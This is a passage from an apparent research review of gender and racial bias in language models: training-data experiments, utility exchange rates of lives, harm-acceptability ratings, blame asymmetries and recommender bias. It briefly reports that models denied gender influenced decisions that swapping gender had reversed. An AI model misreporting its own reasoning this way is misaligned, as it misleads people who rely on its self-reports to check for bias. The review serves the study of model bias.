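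The researchers did not match the texts by topic. Thelwall and Stuart found that women on Reddit write more about family and men more about games, and a test about careers and family could easily pick up such differences. They could push the score either way. A woman's post about her sister's promotion would weaken the link between men and careers, while a post about her mother's cooking would strengthen the link between women and family. These samples of men's and women's text had different effects, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the cause was what people wrote about or how they wrote about it.

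### Text from different regions

Garimella and colleagues also tested racial bias, using text from five regions of the world. The test checks whether a model links European American names and terms with pleasant words more than African American ones. As before, the averages ignore direction. BERT started at 0.23:

| Region of the text | After web pages | After Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.14 | 0.36 |
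| Asia | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Europe | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| North America | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Oceania | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The results for web pages and Reddit comments conflict. With web pages, African text gave the lowest bias of any region and North American text gave nearly the highest. With Reddit comments, African text gave the highest bias and North American text the lowest. The researchers suspect that the Reddit comments they attribute to African Americans are particularly stereotypical, and say this needs more investigation.

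A simpler explanation is that region is a poor proxy for race. People in Africa are not African Americans, and most people in North America are not black. The African web pages came in equal amounts from the national domains of Nigeria, Mali and Gabon. Few people in Mali or Gabon write in English, and for years anyone could register an address under either country's domain for free. The race results are therefore weak evidence of how an author's race affects a model. But they show how much a result can depend on the source of the text, which makes it more reassuring that the gap between men and women appeared in both blogs and Reddit comments.

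### The same text with different pronouns

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, kept the text's authors and topics the same and changed only the pronouns. Pythia is a family of open models trained on the Pile, with many saved checkpoints. For models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers went back to a point 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining 7% of the text, and finished the training. For the 1.4 billion model, they also tried this with the last 21%. Nearly every gendered pronoun in the edited text was now feminine, including those that referred to people with male names, so the edited text was not balanced by gender.

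One of the two stereotype tests, WinoBias, measured how often the models chose the stereotyped pronoun when asked whether "him" or "her" could replace an occupation in a sentence. A rate of one half would mean no bias. The edit lowered the rate at every model size, and the largest model's rate fell from above one half to below it.

The other test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. The edit lowered this score at every model size too, especially in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the score fluctuated during training because of the models or because the test was unreliable. The edit hardly affected the models' ability to predict the last word of a passage.

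Larger models showed less stereotyping on WinoBias and more on CrowS-Pairs. The researchers suggest that the WinoBias result comes from larger models' ability to learn more complex relationships, and that the CrowS-Pairs result comes from their learning biased patterns more strongly. Either explanation could be true, but if greater capacity can explain both less and more stereotyping, it doesn't help much in predicting how size will affect results on another test.

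The WinoBias result could mean that the edit removed links between particular jobs and genders, or that it mostly created a general lean towards "she" and left those links in place. If half the questions are about stereotypically female jobs, a model that always answers "her" will match the stereotype half the time and appear unbiased. A general lean alone would not explain a score well below half unless well under half the questions were about those jobs.

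*Rewriting History* describes a more targeted experiment on two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models read WinoBias sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and had to choose which of the two occupations the pronoun referred to, so always favouring "she" would not help them.

The researchers picked sentences that a model understood correctly only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. They then edited only the training documents that named the occupations in those sentences, changing "he" to "she" for jobs held mostly by men and "she" to "he" for jobs held mostly by women. They retrained the models three times for each version, each time on a short stretch of text. Bias fell in both models and for both kinds of job. It fell more in the smaller model, which had been more biased.

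This is good evidence that pronouns in documents about an occupation help cause the model's stereotype of it. They are not the only cause, since some bias remained. The models had also been trained on plenty of unedited text before the experiment, and many of the edited pronouns probably referred to someone other than the worker.

Balancing the pronouns in a model's training text can greatly change its predictions. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), further training on gender-balanced text cut BERT's bias score for "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08. The paper calculated this score from the probabilities of hidden words.

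### Models trained from scratch

Experiments that start from a trained model can't show what would have happened if the whole corpus had been different. Retraining a large model on each version of a corpus costs too much for most researchers. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) instead uses a small model related to BERT that learns from about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. Each training run takes about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

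Words for men made up 2.07% of the original corpus and words for women 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which balanced the corpus but made it 59% larger. To check whether the extra text mattered, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Training on the balanced corpus clearly reduced bias, while the random duplicates reduced it only slightly. Both models' language skills suffered by about the same amount. Four runs of the balanced version with different random starting points gave similar results.

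A second set of experiments changed the tone of the text. Software identified about 3.4% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Deleting them significantly reduced bias, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect. The researchers also asked a larger language model to rewrite the toxic sentences politely without changing their meaning. To their surprise, this reduced bias only a little.

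Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have added its own biases to the rewritten sentences. Or the meaning of the sentences may have mattered more than their rudeness. A polite claim that women are bad at science still links women with being bad at science. If meaning does matter more, filters that remove insults but keep polite prejudice would have a limited effect.

Their bias score averages CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, another test of stereotypes. Both tests also cover subjects such as race and religion, so the toxicity result is not specifically about gender. The researchers argue that small models can stand in well for BERT, because about eight methods of reducing bias changed the small models and BERT in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.98. But that statistic is calculated from the combination of measures that gives the highest correlation, so it tends to be high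 with so few methods. The researchers recommend confirming any promising result on larger models.

It would also help to repeat these experiments on models that predict the next word, since Weller and colleagues found that the training task affects which pronouns a model predicts.

### Text from different online communities

Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, trained copies of GPT-Neo, a small open model that predicts the next word, on six collections of social media text. Each contained between 1.4 and 2.8 million posts with replies. The researchers then gave the models prompts about 15 social groups, such as "What do you think about women?", and used software to rate the answers from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average ratings for women and men were:

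| Text used for further training | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-Neo) | 0.344 | 0.261 | +0.083 |
| Reddit posts mentioning COVID-19 | 0.017 | −0.057 | +0.074 |
| Ummah (Muslim forum) | 0.214 | 0.172 | +0.042 |
| ChristianChat (Christian forum) | 0.312 | 0.294 | +0.018 |
| r/WallStreetBets (share trading) | 0.018 | 0.017 | +0.001 |
| Cryptocurrency subreddits | 0.236 | 0.242 | −0.006 |
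| r/NoNewNormal (opposed to COVID-19 measures) | 0.045 | 0.066 | −0.021 |

Five of the seven models, including the original, were more positive about women than men. This counts against the idea that text from Reddit simply makes models favour men. However, many of the differences are too small to mean much. Each model wrote about 890 answers per group on average, so if the ratings typically vary by about 0.5 from one answer to the next, differences below about 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Only the original model and the COVID-19 model would then show a clear difference, both in favour of women.

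The ratings also don't measure respect very well. In one answer, the r/WallStreetBets model used a slur to say that there seemed to be more stupid women than stupid men, and the software rated the answer strongly positive, at 0.65. An answer can also score low without being disrespectful. The original model scored 0.427 for rich people and 0.007 for poor people, but the software treats "rich" as a positive word and "poor" as a negative one, and answers often repeat the words in the question.

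Communities differ in their members, subjects and tone, so these results don't isolate the effect of any one of them. The two collections about COVID-19 are the closest to a matched pair. The model trained on posts from all over Reddit was more positive about women by 0.074, while the one trained on r/NoNewNormal was more positive about men by 0.021. Wald and Pfahler had no information about the posters' gender, so the difference could come from who posted, their opinions, or the other subjects they discussed.

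### More and less sexist comments

A 2024 experiment kept the communities roughly the same and varied how sexist the comments were. In *Analysing Effects of Inducing Gender Bias in Language Models*, Gross, Krenn and colleagues collected about 9 million comments from 11 subreddits associated with the "manosphere", a network of forums about masculinity that are often hostile to feminism. A classifier they trained to recognise sexism labelled 1.9 million of the comments as sexist. They trained one copy of BERT on these and another on the same number of comments that the classifier scored as least likely to be sexist.

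The models then filled the gap in thousands of short phrases such as "women are" and "the man is a". Two researchers sorted the negative words into nine categories. The table shows how many different words each model produced only for men and only for women:

| Category (men : women) | Original BERT | Less sexist comments | More sexist comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, including insults and words such as "poison" | 12 : 10 | 10 : 13 | 6 : 29 |
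| Treated as an object or for sale | 5 : 3 | 1 : 7 | 2 : 9 |
| Weak or powerless | 4 : 8 | 6 : 2 | 9 : 5 |
| Violent or powerful | 7 : 1 | 2 : 0 | 2 : 1 |
| All nine categories | 65 : 34 | 26 : 29 | 30 : 51 |

When the categories are added up, the original BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and books, produced almost twice as many negative words for men as for women. After training on the less sexist comments, the numbers were about equal, and after training on the more sexist ones, most of the negative words were for women. The original model's lists were longer partly because the method yields more words of every kind when a model is less certain about its answers, but that doesn't explain why its negative words were mostly about men.

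Both new models also learned the communities' ideas. They used "plate", manosphere slang for one of several women a man is dating, and produced more words about weakness for men than for women. Gross and colleagues link this difference to the belief that men are victims and to rivalry between groups of men on these forums. Text from even hostile male communities can therefore give a model negative associations with men.

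The experiment isolates tone better than a comparison of forums does, but not completely. Comments that a classifier rates as sexist are usually about women, while the least sexist comments may be about video games or exercise, so the two sets probably differed in how often they mentioned women as well as in how they described them. A better comparison would select only comments about women, then divide them into more and less sexist ones. The researchers also trained each model for about 100 passes through the data, long after its performance on new text had begun to worsen, so the models may have memorised particular comments.

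### Different corpora, sizes and stages of training

The same corpus can affect models of different sizes differently. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained 12 versions of BERT from scratch, in four sizes from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia, a sample of Common Crawl, or both. They measured how strongly each model linked 28 occupations with "he" or "she", after subtracting its general preference for either pronoun.

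Gender stereotypes became slightly stronger with size in models trained on Wikipedia, seemed to become weaker in those trained on Common Crawl, and showed no consistent trend in those trained on both. The researchers looked for an explanation in the training text and found that male pronouns were significantly more common near "professor" and "teacher" in Wikipedia, while female pronouns were more common near "nurse" and "teacher" in Common Crawl. For most occupations, the differences between the corpora were not significant.

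On another measure, Common Crawl was worse than Wikipedia, because models trained on it completed sentences about groups such as Muslims and elderly people more negatively. A corpus can therefore look better or worse depending on which bias researchers measure. Ali and colleagues also trained the models for only 8,000 steps, which may have left the larger ones less fully trained than the smaller ones, so the trends might look different after full training.

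None of this predicts how a finished assistant will behave. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write about invented people with a given occupation and education. When the prompt did not specify gender, each stage of post-training made the model more likely to make the person a woman. The models chose women more often than American employment figures would suggest, except in jobs held overwhelmingly by men.

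Some new training text comes from models rather than people. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examined models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, and compared how well they predicted biographies of women and men in the same profession. Among chiropractors, the disadvantage for women's biographies grew from 0.15 in the original model to 0.42 after the first round of training and 0.49 after five more. Among dietitians, the disadvantage for men's biographies grew from 0.12 to 0.50 and then 0.57. Most of the increase in both professions came in the first round. Not every gap widened, and the one for architects almost disappeared.

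### Separating authors from topics

These experiments isolated different things, some much more cleanly than others:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What else probably varied |
|---|---|---|
| Garimella and colleagues | Authors' gender | Topic, tone and whom the authors mentioned |
| Biderman and colleagues | All masculine pronouns | Whether pronouns matched names |
| *Rewriting History* | Pronouns in documents about certain jobs | Whether pronouns matched names |
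| Trhlik and colleagues | Gendered words, or toxic sentences | Corpus size, which they checked separately |
| Wald and Pfahler | Community | Authors, topic and tone |
| Gross and colleagues | How sexist the comments were | Topic and mentions of women |
| Ali and colleagues | Corpus and model size | Nearly everything about the text |

The evidence is best for pronouns, because software can change them without changing the rest of a sentence. Researchers can't change a comment's author this way, so they have to compare different comments by different people, and men and women often write about different topics.

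An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose researchers train models on four sets of comments and get these scores on a test of the link between men and careers:

| | Comments about work | Comments about family |
|---|---|---|
| Written by men | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Written by women | 0.45 | 0.25 |

On either topic, a model trained on men's comments scores only 0.05 higher than one trained on women's. If 80% of men's comments are about work, compared with 30% of women's, and the topic scores average in proportion to each topic's share of the comments, a model trained on a random sample of men's comments would score 0.46 and one trained on women's would score 0.31. Two thirds of that 0.15 difference comes from the choice of topic.

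To isolate the effect of writers' gender, researchers could pair each man's comment with a woman's comment of similar length that replies to the same Reddit post. They would then train copies of one base model on the men's comments, the women's comments and an equal mixture, with several runs of each. They should also split the men's comments randomly in two and train models on each half, to show how much models can differ when the writers' gender is the same. Besides testing links between gender and careers, they could measure pronoun probabilities and how the models evaluate men and women who are otherwise identical. There is enough text for this, since Garimella and colleagues had more than 49 million Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender and used only a tiny fraction of them.

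Matching can make the sample less representative, because women who comment in a programming forum may not write like women elsewhere. A matched comparison would also show only whether men and women teach a model different things when they write about the same subject. A developer who adds more of women's writing to a corpus gets their topics along with their opinions, so the unmatched comparison is a better guide to the total effect of adding it.

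## Whether models prefer some groups to others

A language model may have learned from its corpus that most engineers are men, and still pick the woman when a man and a woman with identical CVs apply for an engineering job. A test of whether it associates engineering with men therefore doesn't show which candidate it will favour.

*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) found stereotyped associations and a preference for women in the same systems. Havinga tested six "decision models", language models that assign a probability to each of a fixed set of answers so that other software can act on the most likely one. On StereoSet, all six preferred the stereotyped version of a sentence to the anti-stereotyped one in 64% to 77% of cases. Havinga then gave them 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, a transplant or a visa, and varied only the person's gender,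 age and race. Five of the six were significantly more likely to give a woman the favourable answer than an otherwise identical man. The sixth was also more likely to favour women, but the difference was not significant.

These preferences were small. Being a woman raised the average probability of a favourable answer by at most 1.5 percentage points, and swapping the man for a woman changed the most likely answer in 1% to 3.5% of cases. In two of the models, age had a larger effect than gender, and it disadvantaged older people.

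### Turning choices into exchange rates

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure such preferences. The researchers described two outcomes to a model, labelled A and B, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer with one letter. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, because models may favour whichever option comes first, and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

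They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. A model's answers vary, so they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. If they are 1 apart and the two variances add up to 1, it is 84%.

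Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. Utilities predicted the choices of larger models better, and those models rarely preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Such cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models.

To compare groups of people, the researchers varied the number of lives, *N*, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

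Since ln 1 = 0, *b* is the utility of one life. The other number, *a*, determines how much the utility rises with the number of lives. Each doubling adds 0.69*a*, whether from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000.

Suppose that *a* is the same for men and women, but *b* is higher for women. One woman's life is then worth *M* men's lives, where

a ln M + b_men = b_women, so M = e^[(b_women − b_men)/a]

If the groups' values of *b* differ by 1 and *a* is 0.5 for both, the exchange rate M is e², or about 7.4. If *a* differs between the groups, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake.

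A moderate lean in a model's choices can produce a very high exchange rate. The table assumes that the two variances add up to 1, and shows how many men's lives equal one woman's:

| Choices for one woman over one man | Gap in *b* | Rate if *a* = 1 | Rate if *a* = 0.5 | Rate if *a* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 55% | 0.13 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
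| 84% | 1.00 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 5.2 | 27 | 720 |

A model that chooses the woman 84% of the time could have an exchange rate of 3 or of 55, depending on *a*. When *a* is low, adding more people to one side hardly changes the model's choice, so only a very large number of men can outweigh one woman. A high rate can therefore reflect a low *a* rather than a strong preference for one group. The formula can also give rates far beyond any quantity in the questions.

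Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to countries, not to men and women. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, although the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

### Men's and women's lives

In October 2025 the blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models, using choices about whom to save from terminal illness. The models generally favored women over men, but by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices implied that one woman was worth about 1.5 men, while GPT-5 Mini's implied that one woman was worth 4.35 men. Most of the models tested favored non-binary people over both.

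Race made a bigger difference than gender. GPT-5 valued all the non-white groups almost equally, but valued white people about a twentieth as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white people an eighth as much as black people and an eighteenth as much as South Asians. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave results much like GPT-5's.

Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only model that came close to valuing people equally by both race and sex. Arctotherium believes that xAI intended this, because equal valuation matches Musk's stated views, but xAI has not explained how it happened. Grok is also the model most likely to have learned from large amounts of text from X, where most American users are men. If text by men simply made models favour men, Grok would be a good model in which to look for that effect, but this test did not find it.

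The *AI Values Dashboard* (2026), from Mazeika's employer, the Center for AI Safety, has newer rankings of prominent people, companies and countries, based on the choices of models including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The rankings of people use four questions, including whom the model trusts more to do the right thing and whose growing influence it would welcome more. Each model gives a brief reason before it chooses.

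The center converts the dashboard's results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means the model should choose the higher-rated person about ten times as often as the other. These ratings are not exchange rates, since the questions contain no quantities. The dashboard does not compare men with women. A reader could compare the ranks of the famous men and women on it, but those people also differ in what they have done.

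### Objections to the exchange rates

Some critics object that a forced choice invents preferences, because a model with no preference between two lives still has to pick one. The method can represent indifference in principle. If a model picks at random or always picks option A, asking each question in both orders gives a 50% split and an exchange rate of 1. But the method treats even a slight lean as a willingness to trade lives.

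Models often give a neutral answer when one is offered. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models, when asked what they preferred, answered "equal preference" or "depends" in 48.2% to 100% of cases. Havinga found the same with a question about gender. Six models had to guess the gender of a child who had written a phrase that contained no clue to it, and two answered "girl" more than 80% of the time. When Havinga added the option "can't tell", four models chose it every time, and the other two chose it in 92% and 79% of cases.

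The forced choices are still meaningful. Someone who asks a model to pick one of two equal candidates for a job also leaves it no neutral option, and a slight lean could then decide every close case. But because the choices are forced, a model with an exchange rate of 4 may not value one group four times as much as another in any ordinary sense.

Exchange rates also depend on what the question calls people. Arctotherium found that Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group in a comparison about immigration, and more than 40 times as much as native-born Americans. It valued "illegal aliens" less than every other group except immigration officers. The two terms refer to the same people, so at least part of the difference comes from the tone of the words. "Men" and "women" may differ in tone too. Repeating the test with pairs such as "fathers" and "mothers" or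 "grandfathers" and "grandmothers" would show whether the preference for women depends on the words used.

The task around a question can change a model's answer even when the question's wording stays the same. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, including preventing a death in each of seven parts of the world. The models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall order of the outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. In every context, saving a life tended to rank above receiving money. But the order within the human lives category was among the least stable. The correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across the models, and for one model it was 0.42.

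Comparisons that involved the Reddit post produced 39% larger shifts in rank than the others. Asking with no task is the standard way to measure preferences, but it gave the second most unusual set of answers, so it is not a neutral baseline. In a related test of how one of the models ranked countries, rewording the question significantly changed only 10% of the results, compared with 37% for changing the task.

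Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates vary between contexts, with the highest typically 2.47 times the lowest. They calculated these rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero, so the figure can't be applied directly to Arctotherium's results. The ratio becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which may explain why some rates varied more than a hundredfold.

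Finally, most of these tests require models to answer immediately. Mazeika has said in an online discussion that letting models reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. If so, the high rates describe snap judgements, and people using a model that reasons before answering may see much weaker preferences.

Because of these objections, no single exchange rate can be read as the value a model places on a life. The direction of the preference is better supported, because experiments that do not use exchange rates often find it too. In Havinga's yes-or-no decisions, other racial groups did better than white people in nearly every comparison, as in Arctotherium's results, but the effects were far smaller. The largest would raise a 50% chance of a favourable answer to about 55%. Havinga tested different models, so the difference in size is not entirely due to the method, but a twentyfold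 exchange rate does not imply anything like a twentyfold difference in treatment.

### Harming a man or a woman

Other researchers have asked models how acceptable it is to harm someone for a greater good. Havinga asked the six decision models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to insult, harass, abuse or torture a man or a woman to stop a nuclear apocalypse, a pandemic or a bomb, or to save hostages or a kidnapped child. Havinga varied the wording and reversed the scale in half the questions to make sure that neither explained the result.

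In all 120 comparisons (six models, four acts and five emergencies), the average rating was higher when the victim was a man. The comparisons are not independent, since they share models and wordings, and insults are not the same as violence. The gaps ranged from a negligible 0.03 points to more than 2.5. When Havinga counted only each model's most likely answer, as an application would, 85 comparisons showed a gap in the same direction and 35 showed none.

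The gap almost disappeared for harassment, abuse and torture when there was no emergency to justify them. It was also much smaller in a short story in which either Amanda uses violence against Adam or Andrew uses it against Anna. In 2024, GPT-4 rated Amanda's violence 4.65 points more acceptable than Andrew's, but the difference in Havinga's six models was between 0 and 0.88 points.

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, put the nuclear question to ten general-purpose models from nine companies. They asked each version 50 times, in a new chat each time. The table gives the average ratings, where 1 means that the model strongly disagrees that the act is acceptable and 7 that it strongly agrees:

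| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
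| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |

Bolzoni and Capraro emphasise how much the models differ. GPT-5.5 almost completely rejected harming a woman but tended to accept harming a man, while Claude Fable 5 made hardly any distinction. But wherever the ratings differed, the models rated harming a man as more acceptable. This happened in 13 of the 20 comparisons, and the ratings were identical in the other 7.

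Identical ratings are also weak evidence that a model is impartial. Llama 4 Scout gave everything the lowest possible rating and DeepSeek V4-Flash gave everything the highest, so neither model's ratings could show a difference. The averages may understate the gap in two other models because Bolzoni and Capraro left out refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8 times and Claude Fable 5 refused 16 times, always when the victim was a woman.

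Across the ten models, the average gap was 2.13 points for abuse but only 0.78 for torture. This suggests that part of the result comes from the phrase "abuse a woman", which is closely tied to public debate about domestic violence, rather than from a general tendency to give women's suffering more weight. Bolzoni and Capraro used only one wording, so they could not separate these explanations. Havinga varied the wording and still found some gap for every act.

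Near-equality on one test is only limited evidence that a model treats men and women equally. Grok 4.1 Fast rated abusing a man 1.68 points more acceptable than abusing a woman, although its predecessor valued men's and women's lives almost equally in Arctotherium's test. xAI may have changed the model between versions, or equal exchange rates between men's and women's lives may not carry over to a question about abuse.

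### Blame for the same behaviour

Models may also judge men and women differently for the same wrongdoing. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on GAMA-Bench, a collection of 1,298 stories in which the narrator admits to bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner, spends the money meant for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and tells the partner to trust the narrator's vision. The researchers wrote each story without gender, then made two copies, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

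Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, rated the answers. The table shows the average difference between the answers to men and to women, so a positive number means that men got more:

| Measure | Stories about couples | Stories about public disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning words per answer | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Sympathetic words per answer | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Severity of the behaviour (1 to 5) | +0.40 | +0.04 |
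| Share of the answer showing empathy for the narrator | −9 points | −4 points |
| Share of the answer correcting or lecturing the narrator | +14 points | +9 points |
| Answers that put all the blame on the narrator | +23 points | +6 points |

All ten models blamed men more often in both kinds of story. In the stories about couples, the gap in full blame ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

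The stories about public disputes are a better test of the effect of the wrongdoer's gender because they don't state the other person's gender. Every story about a couple pairs a man with a woman, so changing the narrator's gender also changes the victim's. A model that judged harm to women more harshly would then blame men more, even if it judged male and female wrongdoers alike. Stories about same-sex couples could separate these effects. For now, the 6-point gap in the public disputes is a safer estimate of the effect of the narrator's gender alone, although that effect could be larger in relationships.

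Because a model that rates answers may have its own biases, Si and colleagues repeated the ratings with GPT-5.4, which agreed on the direction of the gap in 97.5% of the results. Three people also compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's gender. Their majority view matched the direction of the automatic ratings in 76% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the measure. Versions of the Qwen model that reason before answering did not consistently have smaller gaps, and some had larger ones. Reasoning may therefore bring exchange rates closer to 1 without making models' advice more even-handed.

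When two people disagree and neither has clearly done wrong, gender has a smaller effect. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, wrote dilemmas in Chinese in which two people propose different decisions based on different values, such as security and personal freedom. They gave one proposal to a man and the other to a woman, then swapped the genders. The swap changed a model's decision in 8.1% of cases, averaged across seven models.

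Some of these changes are probably just instability. The decision also changed in 5.0% of cases when the researchers changed both people from men to women, even though neither version offered a choice between a man and a woman. But instability alone should favour men and women equally often, and when swapping the genders changed the decision, the models sided with the woman both times in 69% to 99% of cases. Most decisions did not change, so overall the models chose the woman's proposal only 51.8% to 54.6% of the time.

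Liu and colleagues also asked the models whether gender had influenced their decisions. The models often answered no, even when changing the genders had reversed the decision. Asking a model whether it is biased is therefore much less reliable than testing it.

Grammatical person can affect models' moral judgments, as well as gender. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) rewrote each of 550 short claims, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", in 26 ways, with subjects such as "you", "she", "Ethan" or "they, a non-binary person". Nine models then classified all 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair. They tended to favour non-binary people and disfavour men, but they also judged sentences with "you" more harshly than sentences in the third person.

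One of the largest gaps that Fernandes and colleagues report combines these effects. The most accurate model was 22.9% more likely to classify a sentence as unfair when it addressed a group of men as "you". Some of the wording is also awkward. Someone who says "I, as a man, deserve a raise" may seem to be giving their gender as a reason for the raise, which would be unfair. The same is true of "as a woman", but a model may be more likely to treat that as a complaint about discrimination. Sentences that use only "he" or "she" avoid this problem.

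The most accurate model in this study was Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, a version of the model that came close to equality in Arctotherium's test. This result and the one for Grok 4.1 Fast suggest that the model came close to equality only on the questions about saving lives.

### Preferences that need no group label

All the tests described so far give the model someone's gender. A model can also favour a group without being told who belongs to it, by preferring the kind of text that the group tends to write. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, tested this with 10,000 posts from X by 1,000 people who had reported their gender, age, race and other characteristics in a survey. They divided the posts into 100 sets of 100 and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini to recommend 10 from each set. In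 the simplest version, they gave the models only the text of the posts.

The models tended to recommend longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. With a neutral prompt, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they recommended than among the rest. Older people write more posts on these topics, which made up 15.3% of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over. Although the models weren't shown anyone's age, the oldest group's share of the recommended posts was 3.5 points higher than its share of the rest, while the share for people aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. Authors on the political left and right also had a larger share of the recommended posts than of the rest, and those in the centre had a smaller one. The share for black authors was between 1.6 and 2.7 points lower.

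For gender, the result depended on the model and the instructions. Claude and Gemini favoured posts by men, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured posts by women. When Pagan and colleagues asked for popular or engaging posts, the gender gap almost disappeared. When they asked for controversial posts, all three models favoured men, whose share of the recommended posts was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rest. So a model that judges men more harshly when it is given their gender could still favour men's posts when gender is left out.

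Accounting for differences in topic, length and tone shrank the typical gap between groups by only about a third. The models may have responded to other features of the writing, including ones that indirectly reveal who the author is. Giving the models each author's characteristics made little further difference, at least when they already had data on an account's followers and a post's likes. Hiding authors' gender from a recommender would therefore do little to balance whose posts it shows.

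The exact figures may not apply to X as a whole, because the survey's respondents were older and more centrist than X's users. The results still matter for training data as well as for readers. X has begun using Grok to help choose which posts people see, and posts that more people see can collect more likes and replies. If developers select text by popularity, as Dolma's developers did with Reddit comments, the posts a recommender shows could affect whose writing later models learn from.

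## Where preferences between groups come from

The belief that text written mostly by men makes models favour men rests on four premises:

1. Men write more of the text than women do.
2. Writers favour their own gender.
3. A model adopts the valuation of its average writer.
4. Post-training leaves that valuation in place.

If all four premises were true, finished models would favour men. Most tests of their choices and moral judgements find the opposite, so at least one must be wrong.

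The first is probably true of most large corpora, but not of every kind of text that matters here. On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and commenters decide whether the poster was to blame. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, identified the gender and age of 105,376 people from their posts there, and 69% were women. Women also wrote 81% of the 126,716 comments in the final sample. The sample leaves out commenters who never posted a story with their age and gender, so women's true share could be quite different, but they may well write most of the text in this forum.

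### Do men favour men?

People favour their own group in many settings, but men show little preference for men. *The Development of Gender Stereotypes About Service* summarises research in which both girls and boys associated their own gender with positive words. The association was stronger in girls, and adult men did not show it. *Nationality dominates gender in decision-making in the Dictator and Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports that both women and men had an implicit preference for women.

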